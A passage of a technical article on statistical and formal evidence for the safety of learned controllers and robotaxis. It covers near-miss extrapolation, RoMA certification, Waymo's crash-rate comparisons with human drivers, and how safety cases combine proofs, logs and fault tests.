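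The guarantee depends on the crash region being monotone. In the test, a fixed formula controlled the car, and plots for pairs of inputs suggested that harder braking by the leader always made a crash more likely. A learned controller may not follow this pattern. For example, a network might brake correctly for a car that stops suddenly but fail to brake for one that slows gently, because its training data contained few such cases. The method would then use a safe run with hard braking to wrongly classify the gentle case as safe. A neural network verifier could search for such exceptions in a small controller, but it can't handle a large one that steers by camera.

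### Extrapolation from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so it is tempting to use them to predict the crash rate. Extreme value theory provides a formula. If y is how far a danger score exceeds a high threshold, the probability of exceeding it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(-y/σ).

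Suppose the delivery robot completes 10,000 runs without a crash but comes within 1 m of an obstacle in 100 of them. Let y be how far inside that 1 m it gets, so y = 1 m is a crash, and suppose σ is 0.2 m. The estimated crash rate depends strongly on the shape:

| Shape ξ | Near misses that become crashes | Crash rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| -0.2 | None | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.7 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 3.1 in 10,000 |

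With 100 near misses, the 95% margin for ξ is about 0.2 either way, so the data are consistent with all three rows. The last row is no better than the bound of 3 in 10,000 that the same crash-free runs support without extrapolation. The tester could lower the threshold to get more near misses, which would narrow the range, but the formula is less accurate further from the extremes. Bai and Lam note that choices like this threshold affect the accuracy of these methods and make their uncertainty hard to judge.

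Near misses must also share their causes with crashes to be useful for estimating the crash rate. A robot that brakes late will have many near misses and an occasional crash. But if its camera fails to detect a glass door, it hits the door at full speed with no near misses beforehand. A robot that deliberately passes close to walls will have many near misses, but they are a poor guide to its crash rate.

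A tester can check part of the extrapolation by fitting the curve to mild near misses and comparing the number of severe ones it predicts with the number observed. A wrong prediction is a good reason to abandon the curve, but a correct one supports it only within the range of severity that the data cover.

### Certification with RoMA

Levy and Perl propose extrapolating from a network's scores instead of from physical near misses. An authority would first set a tolerable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. The developer would then use an existing statistical method, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), to check whether the network's failure probability is within the limit.

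RoMA starts with one input, such as a camera image of a pedestrian that the network classifies correctly:

1. It generates many slightly altered versions of the image.
2. For each version, it records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and tests again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score passes a critical threshold.

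A second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many randomly chosen images, averages the probabilities and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the result is within the authority's limit. If the scores don't follow a normal curve even after rescaling, the developer can narrow the range of disturbances or, if the problem is small enough, count every possible case.

The proposal's example is an automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Levy and Perl divide this allowance among glare, lens scratches and sensor noise according to how often each occurs. They describe the example as a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate.

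On the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of those found by exact counting, and it took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. In a test on language models with typing errors in their input, RoMA estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%, even though the scores did not follow a normal curve. These results support using RoMA for common failures, but they don't show that it works for a one-in-a-billion failure, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as that probability.

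A normal curve can fit the sampled scores well and still greatly underestimate the probability of failure. Suppose the scores of 1,000 altered images closely follow a normal curve, and the threshold is six standard deviations above their average. The curve gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. But suppose that one alteration in 10,000 hides the pedestrian's outline and pushes the score past the threshold. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 images contains this alteration. If none does, the scores pass the test for normality, even though the true failure probability is 100,000 times the estimate.

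Even if the normal curve were exactly right, 1,000 images would determine its width only to within about 4%. An error of that size changes the estimated failure probability by a factor of four or five.

The margin in gRoMA creates another obstacle. Levy and Perl point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required number of images in advance, but they don't give the number for their example. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it is

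ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸

A computer testing a million images per second would need about 73,000 years. Counting failures directly would take far fewer images, since 4.6 billion independent images without a failure support the same limit at the same confidence. RoMA could be useful for modest limits such as 1%, but no published work yet justifies using its fitted curve to certify a brake to a limit of 10⁻⁹.

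### From the simulator to the road

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their crash probability is meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. With an inaccurate model, the method can still find dangerous situations, but its estimate of how often they occur may be wrong, even if it is precise.

A small error in the model can cause a large error in the estimated probability of a rare event. If real gusts vary 10% more than simulated ones, the probability of exceeding 4.753 rises from 1 to almost 8 in a million. A 10% margin of error from importance sampling doesn't include this error, and more simulated runs don't reduce it.

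The tester can improve the model by measuring its inputs. Every real run provides data on gusts, brakes and sensor errors, whether or not the robot crashes. The tester can then reweight the old simulated runs instead of repeating them. After 1,000 gust measurements, the spread of the gusts is known to within about 4.4%, so the crash rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 in a million. This range assumes that gusts follow a normal curve out to 4.753 standard deviations, which 1,000 measurements can't establish.

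Another way to estimate the real robot's failure rate is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on the robot, then add the average difference (real minus simulated) to the simulated rate. Statisticians call this a control variate. Suppose the robot leaves its lane in 2% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 200 paired runs, the simulated robot leaves its lane 4 times and the real one 8 times. The correction is (8 - 4)/200, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 4%.

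The margin is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the 200 real runs alone, so the simulator hardly helped. Simulated and real outcomes differed in six runs. If they had differed in only two, the margin would have been 1.4 points. The method is therefore useful only when the simulator predicts the outcomes of individual runs well.

The correction can't make a one-in-a-million crash estimate reliable. In 200 paired runs, neither robot would crash, so the correction would be zero. But the same result is consistent with the real robot crashing in up to 1.5% of runs and the simulator missing every crash.

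Real trials are more informative if the tester concentrates them where the simulator predicts the change from safe to unsafe. For the gusts, the tester could use a wind machine to produce strengths between 4 and 5. If the real robot begins to crash at 4.5 instead of 4.753, the corrected crash rate is 3.4 in a million. A few dozen trials might be enough to find this threshold, because the tester doesn't have to wait for rare gusts to occur.

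Feng and colleagues applied a similar method to a real automated car on test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic around it. Because the car is real, errors in a model of its brakes or steering no longer affect the result. The traffic still comes from a model, so the car will never encounter a cyclist if that model doesn't include any.

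## Reading crash rates from vehicles in service

Robotaxis in service cover distances too long for any test programme. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Enough crashes have occurred over this distance to measure some crash rates well, but whether those rates are low depends on which human drivers they are compared with.

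### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers from July 2021 to December 2024. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It began with crash reports that operators must file under a federal order. At the time, the order covered almost any physical contact, so the reports included a parking gate's arm hitting a car.

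After removing duplicates, the team had 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 with a usable description. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

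The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas. Driverless Waymos did not use freeways during the study, so the human data exclude them too. The table gives crashes per million miles, with 95% intervals from the Poisson formula.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.56) | 4.63 | -76% |
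| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01 to 2.30) | 2.40 | -35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43 to 2.53) | 4.01 | -71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44 to 13.0) | 3.48 | +3% |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 (0.99 to 1.64) | 4.06 | -68% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the total, but Austin's two crashes are consistent with a crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

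The total also mixes cities in different proportions for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo drove 32% of its miles in San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest, while humans drove 12% of theirs there. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city lowers the human total to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The latest release as of late November, with data to June 2026, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. That corresponds to about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, so the 95% interval for the reduction is narrow, from 79% to 85%.

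Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which is 55 fewer than expected. These figures imply 3 crashes against 58 expected, and the percentages for each city suggest that two were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. With so few crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The releases to December 2025 and March 2026 also imply about three serious crashes, although Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles between the end of December and the end of June. The count may have stayed the same partly because of a delay in the records. Waymo uses the police report to classify a crash as serious, and if it can't get the report before publication, it lists the severity as unknown. One more confirmed case would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

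### Why deaths remain undecided

At the 2013 US death rate, crashes would have killed about three people over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would not quite be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate is lower than the 2013 US rate.

In the IIHS data, human drivers in the study areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which would be about six over Waymo's distance. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which are safer per mile. With six expected, zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence of an improvement, but two or three would not.

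Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024. Waymo's later figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so some, all or none of the three serious crashes could have been fatal. The company considers its mileage too small to compare deaths separately. It instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator and are limited to crashes that human drivers caused, so they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash.

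### Unreported human crashes

Operators must report minor contacts that human drivers often settle privately or ignore. Comparing all reported robotaxi incidents with police records would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are. In an earlier Waymo study covering 7.1 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) could not reach a conclusion about minor crashes because they had no matching human benchmark.

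Waymo corrects the human figures for injury crashes using a federal estimate that 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. If that estimate is right, the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68). Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

Teoh and colleagues' method depends on judgement. They judged 308 driverless Waymo incidents too minor for a police report, and about 139 of those judgements would have to be wrong for Waymo's crash rate to match the human rate. Police were involved in 16% of all the incidents the team judged too minor and in 68% of those it was sure warranted a report, which suggests that the judgements were reasonable but not exact.

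Fleet and national crash figures also often use different units. A fleet's rate counts its own vehicles that crash, while published national totals often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. The US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

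### Different roads and hours

Crash rates can differ because of where and when the vehicles drive, which statisticians call *confounding*. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles on quiet streets and six times on busy ones, and drive half their miles on each. Their overall rate is 4 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with the same crash rate as humans on each type of street, but with 90% of its miles on quiet ones, has an overall rate of 2.4, which looks like a 40% improvement.

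Both comparisons exclude freeways, but the driving they compare still differs. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody publishes human mileage at each speed limit, so the effect of this difference can't be calculated. The effect of time of day can't be calculated either, because crash rates are higher late at night but the official mileage figures are annual averages.

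Waymo adjusts for location by giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. This matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. The IIHS area also includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo concentrates on the dense centre. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but 47% below the IIHS figure.

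Waymo's weighting matches its routes better, but the size of the reduction in San Francisco clearly depends on it. It is more certain that there is a reduction. For differences in routes alone to explain the 68% reduction in the IIHS study, human drivers on Waymo's routes would have to crash only a third as often as drivers in the surrounding area, and dense districts usually have more crashes.

### Average or attentive drivers

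The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so it is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. It doesn't show whether a robotaxi drives as well as a sober, attentive person, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating the average doesn't make a vehicle "safe". Waymo has a model of an attentive driver for simulated conflicts, but it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because no one knows how many miles they drive.

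Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that ordinary traffic includes old cars, so the comparison may mostly reflect the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo worked with the insurer Swiss Re on the study.

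### Fault and empty cars

Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault. This avoids disputes over blame and includes crashes that the robotaxi provoked, for example by stopping unexpectedly. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, but that figure is based on 13 crashes and could be due to chance.

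Assigning fault is difficult because the operators write the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes of automated vehicles from these descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. The way operators describe a crash may also influence human readers.

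Injury rates have a further bias because an empty car has no occupants to injure. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes were empty. Jang found an injury in 28% of the driverless crashes studied, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. The share was 44% for occupied robotaxis, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Airbag deployments help check for this bias because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent than the human benchmark, so empty seats are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's reduction.

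### Operators that don't publish mileage

Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven, and only Waymo published enough mileage for the IIHS comparison. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same criteria, compared with Waymo's 64. Without enough mileage data from Cruise, nobody can tell which company had the lower crash rate. The Waymo results therefore don't support a claim about robotaxis in general.

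Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. But a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method can't establish that a fleet is safe.

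An analyst who used towing as a sign of severity would count many minor crashes as serious, because operators often tow an automated vehicle that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. Across all operators, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

IIHS president David Harkey said current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, listing driverless and supervised miles separately.

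### Many software versions in one record

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on many software releases. The pooled crash rate is an average weighted by the miles driven on each release, and a new release's rate can be higher or lower.

Suppose a new version drives 10 million miles and has serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers, or about two over that distance. The pooled count would rise from 3 to 5, against 60 expected, and the published reduction would still be 92%. The new version would also have a 12% chance of having no serious crashes over those miles, which would increase the published reduction.

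Waymo argues that pooling miles across versions is normal in research on vehicle safety and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. Pooling is suitable for measuring how the service has affected safety so far, but certifying the current version requires evidence about that version. How long the fleet needs to collect that evidence depends on the type of crash.

Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. If the whole fleet ran one software version, it would have about 15 injury crashes a week at the human benchmark rate, compared with fewer than 3 at Waymo's average rate. A version that crashed as often as human drivers would stand out within days. Showing that a version beats the human benchmark for serious crashes would take at least 14 million miles without one, or nearly four weeks of driving. The same test for deaths would take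 275 million miles, or about 70 weeks, and a developer is unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long.

Waymo evaluates each version against the company's own criteria before release. It later uses the fleet's crash data to check that process, not to approve the release.

### The vehicle and the learned component

A crash record reflects the whole service, including the networks, conventional software, sensors, brakes, maintenance and the remote staff who can assist a Waymo on request. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* examined 45 major crashes. The one most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin, when a front wheel came off. That crash belongs in the vehicle's record, but it gives no information about how well a network steers.

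A vehicle with a poor learned controller can also have a low crash rate if a run-time guard corrects most of the controller's dangerous commands. Suppose the controller gives a dangerous command once every 10,000 miles, and the guard fails to correct one in 1,000 of these. The vehicle then crashes once every 10 million miles, as often as an unguarded vehicle whose controller gives a dangerous command once every 10 million miles. The first controller would crash 1,000 times as often in a vehicle without the guard.

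To learn about the controller itself, the operator has to log its commands before anything corrects them, along with each intervention by the guard or remote staff. In this example, dangerous commands are far more common than crashes. About 30 would occur in 300,000 miles, enough for a rough estimate of their rate.

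## Combining proofs and test results in a safety case

An operator who logs a machine's sensor readings can count how often the assumptions behind a proof fail in service. This count connects a worst-case guarantee to a crash rate. If a robot can't exceed its speed limit while the assumptions hold, every overspeed crash has to begin with a broken assumption. Therefore

rate of overspeed crashes ≤ rate of broken assumptions × chance that a break leads to a crash

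### The calculation for the delivery robot

The delivery robot never exceeds 10.8 m/s as long as the wind adds at most 0.5 m/s² and the speedometer is wrong by at most 0.3 m/s. Suppose each robot in a fleet also carries an independent speed sensor, and 200,000 hours of logs show two speedometer errors of more than 0.3 m/s. The Poisson bound for two events is 6.30, so with 95% confidence the rate of such errors is at most

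6.30 ÷ 200,000 = 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or 3.15 per 100,000 hours. Engineers then make the speedometer fail on purpose, which they call *fault injection*. If 299 injected faults cause no crash, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such faults lead to one. The product is

3.15 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or about 3 crashes in 10 million hours.

The confidence in this figure is at least 90%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the product can be too low only if at least one of them is. The chance of that is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, even if the two errors are related. Computing each bound at 97.5% confidence gives at least 95% confidence overall and raises the figure to 4.4 crashes in 10 million hours.

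Direct testing would take about 7.3 million hours without an overspeed crash to support the same claim at 90% confidence. A hundred robots working 2,000 hours a year would collect the 200,000 hours of logs in one year, but the direct test would take them about 37 years.

Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs in a similar way, but its crash-rate estimate is too low if the robot also crashes in conditions the tester left out. Here, the proof rules out overspeed while its assumptions hold, so the fault tests don't have to cover conditions where they hold.

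### What can make the product wrong

The injected faults have to resemble real ones. Suppose one in ten real speedometer faults is a stuck reading, which always leads to a crash, but the engineers injected only brief errors. The chance of a crash after a fault is then at least 10%, ten times the bound. An empty test track also makes the measured crash rate too low, because a speeding robot has nothing to hit. Engineers can avoid this by counting every breach of the speed limit as a crash.

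The logs have to catch the errors. If the independent sensor reveals only half of them, the bound on their rate doubles.

The proof also assumes that the plant model is correct. The logs can be used to test this. They cover 200,000 hours and contain 7.2 billion updates, and for each update the model predicts a range for the next speed. A recorded speed outside that range violates the assumption, whether the cause is a steep hill or a faulty motor.

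Each further assumption adds another product to the total. Suppose the same logs contain no wind stronger than the assumed 0.5 m/s², and 299 tests with stronger artificial wind cause no crash. The calculation now combines four bounds, each with 97.5% confidence, and the total is 6.7 crashes in 10 million hours, with at least 90% confidence overall.

These figures cover only crashes caused by overspeed. If the customer accepts one crash of any kind in a million hours, overspeed uses up two thirds of that allowance. The remaining third has to cover every other hazard, such as an undetected pedestrian or a loose wheel, and each hazard needs separate evidence.

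### Perception errors

The same reasoning works for a controller that relies on a camera. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, join a statistical bound on perception errors to a reachability proof. They get the bound from *conformal prediction*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In its simplest form, the tester records the largest error in each of N runs, sorts these errors and takes the one at position

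(N + 1)(1 - α), rounded up

A new run from the same conditions stays within the error bound with probability at least 1 - α. For 1,500 runs and α = 5%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error. The reachability tool then computes its enclosure as if the bound always held. A new run can leave the enclosure only if its error exceeds the bound, so it stays inside with probability at least 95%.

A single bound for all states is often too loose, because a camera may blur at high speed and work well otherwise. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions, compute a bound for each, and make the allowed failure probabilities add up to 5%. They tested this with blurred camera images on a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill. With seven regions, the enclosures were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that varied only with time, but the computation took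 256 hours instead of 48.

A 95% guarantee per run is much weaker than the robot's result, since it allows one run in 20 to leave the enclosure. Reducing that to one in a million by the same method would take at least 999,999 recorded runs. The fault tests improve the robot's result by a factor of 100, whereas Geng and colleagues in effect count every broken error bound as a failure.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines a proof about a collision-avoidance network with a probabilistic model of the aircraft's motion. A verifier finds every advisory the network could give in each small cell of the state space. The model then turns these sets of advisories into a probabilistic safety guarantee for the closed loop.

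### Goal Structuring Notation

The robot's calculation relies on a proof, logs and fault tests. A safety case shows how these support the claim, and several of the road-vehicle standards require one. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers began to require an explicit argument in the 1970s and to organise it around claims and evidence in the 1990s.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw the argument in a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, and each claim branches into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the current reference and includes a six-step method for building the tree.

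*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system that uses a Safety Net, a network with a table of corrections. The comparison below outlines its argument, based on a summary by Christensen and colleagues, alongside one for the delivery robot.

| GSN element | Purpose | Aircraft controller | Delivery robot |
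|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The controller gives the same advice as the original logic | Overspeed causes at most 3.15 crashes in 10 million hours |
| Strategy | Explains how narrower claims support it | Separate the inputs the network handles correctly from those in the table | Separate the hours when the assumptions hold from those when they fail |
| Solution | Points to evidence | Formal verification results and performance measurements | The proof, the logs and the fault tests |
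| Context | Sets the scope | The input ranges of the original logic | The mapped delivery area and its weather |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes as true | The original logic is safe | Injected faults resemble real ones |

Gabreau and colleagues map the evidence to objectives in the draft that became ARP6983/ED-324. They warn that parts of the argument may have to change to fit the final standard.

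Bloomfield and Rushby want each step in the tree to be deductive, meaning that the narrower claims guarantee the broader one. This often requires an extra claim that is easy to miss. For example, adding up the crash rates for overspeed, undetected pedestrians and loose wheels gives the robot's total crash rate only if no other hazard exists. The case must therefore include evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

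The FAA's research report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) is more ambitious. It develops a safety argument for a learned component at level A, where aviation has no accepted way to certify one. The report doesn't approve the system.

### Confirmation bias

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review concluded that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was largely a paperwork exercise, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), the people who wrote the safety case assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown safely for years.

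Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, sees confirmation bias as a general problem. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends that developers try to show how the system could become unsafe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a case free of this bias.

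The team could bias the robot's safety calculation in many ways. If it dismisses the two speedometer errors as logging glitches, the bound on the error rate falls from 3.15 to 1.5 per 100,000 hours. It could also inject only faults that it expects the robot to survive.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that bias is a credible risk, but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who review civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. Another message on that list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment with and without a safety-case regime. These replies suggest that bias isn't peculiar to safety cases, but they are practitioners'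 impressions and don't show that bias is rare. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases work, partly because industries produce them in such different ways.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose two practical defences. The first is to search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and to record what the team did about each. The second is for a reviewer to write a *countercase*, an argument that the system is unsafe, and see how much of it the evidence refutes.

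Their other defence is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of this is

(P(e | claim) - P(e | counterclaim)) ÷ (P(e | claim) + P(e | counterclaim))

where e is the evidence. It is near 0 for evidence that can't tell the two apart and near 1 for evidence that strongly favours the claim. Suppose the claim is that 0.1% of speedometer faults cause a crash, and the counterclaim is 1%. Twenty fault tests without a crash score only 0.09, because a robot of either kind would probably pass. A clean record of 299 tests scores 0.87. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to exact values, since engineers rarely know the probabilities.

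### Doubts about the model

A confidence figure can also leave out some doubts. The 90% in the robot's calculation accounts for chance variation in the logs and fault tests, but not for the possibility that the plant model is wrong in a way the logs didn't reveal.

Suppose an engineer sees a 10% chance of an error that invalidates the proof. In that case only the direct record remains. If the 200,000 hours contained no overspeed crash, they support a bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Weighting the two possibilities gives

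0.9 × 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is more than five times the original figure. Even a 1% doubt raises it by almost half. This calculation mixes personal judgement with confidence bounds, so it is only a rough guide. It does suggest that checking the model can be worth more than running further fault tests.

Some researchers would also calculate a confidence value for the entire safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA study, found little evidence that any technique for doing this gives trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test.

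The alternative is to leave each doubt, or defeater, visible. Under the rules that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes, the team must refute a defeater, reduce its effect or openly accept it as a remaining risk. If the doubt is significant and the team can do none of these, the case fails. For example, a reviewer might notice that the robot's speedometer and its independent sensor share a power supply, so low voltage could make both read too low at once. The logs would then show no disagreement, however many hours the team recorded, but giving the sensor its own power supply would remove the doubt.

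### What to redo after a change

A safety case describes one version of a machine in one operating domain. After a change to either, the team has to check which evidence in the tree still applies.

| Change | Redo | May carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | The proof, the fault tests and the check of the converted code | Logs of sensor errors, if the errors don't depend on how the robot drives |
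| New speed sensor | The error logs and fault tests, and the proof if errors can be larger | Tests of the motor and brakes |
| Wider operating domain | The hazard list, and the logs and fault tests in the new conditions; the proof if any assumed limit grows | The claim for the old domain |
| New motor, brakes or load | The plant model, the proof and the fault tests | Logs of sensor errors |
| New on-board computer | The checks of rounding and timing, and the proof if errors or delays exceed its allowance | Logs of sensor errors |

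The condition in the first row, that the recorded runs come from the same controller the proof covers, matters most for cameras. Geng and colleagues require it because a different controller takes the machine to different places, where the camera may make different errors. A wheel sensor is less likely to have this problem.

A new speed sensor has no record, so the fleet would have to log about 95,000 hours without an error beyond the limit to restore the bound of 3.15 errors per 100,000 hours.

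Evidence from an earlier version of a system can look stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges whether tests have passed and that engineers validated on the previous version. If the requirements have changed, that validation is no evidence that the program correctly judges tests of the changed requirements.

A run-time guard can reduce the work after retraining. The delivery robot's guard caps the acceleration whatever the network commands, so a proof about the guard still holds when the network changes. The team still has to repeat the fault tests, because the network's behaviour can affect what happens when the guard's assumptions fail. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates for models that change often, but the team would still have to gather the new evidence.

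### A reviewer's checklist

The GSN standard includes a process for reviewing the argument itself. The questions below concern the evidence for a learned controller.

| Question | Send the case back if |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | It says "safe" or "certified" without a property or rate and an operating domain |
| Does the formula match the danger? | It limits the measured speed, or ignores what happens between updates |
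| What does the proof cover? | It covers only the network's outputs, or ends before the journey does |
| Can the verifier be trusted? | It is unsound, or checked a different network from the one on board |
| How often does each assumption fail? | Nobody has measured it |
| Is the plant model right? | Nobody has compared its predictions with logs from the real machine |
| Did the testers follow a plan? | They extended the test, dropped failures, or picked the best of many controllers without testing it again |
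| Do the tests resemble service? | They cover only dry roads, or only one kind of fault |
| How many bounds does the final figure combine? | The stated confidence is that of a single bound |
| Can the guard fail together with the network? | They share a sensor, a power supply or a map |
| What about other hazards? | The total leaves some out, or nobody has argued that the list is complete |
| Who tried to prove the case wrong? | Nobody did, or only the team that wrote it |
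| Which version does the evidence describe? | It describes an earlier one, and nobody has explained why it still applies |
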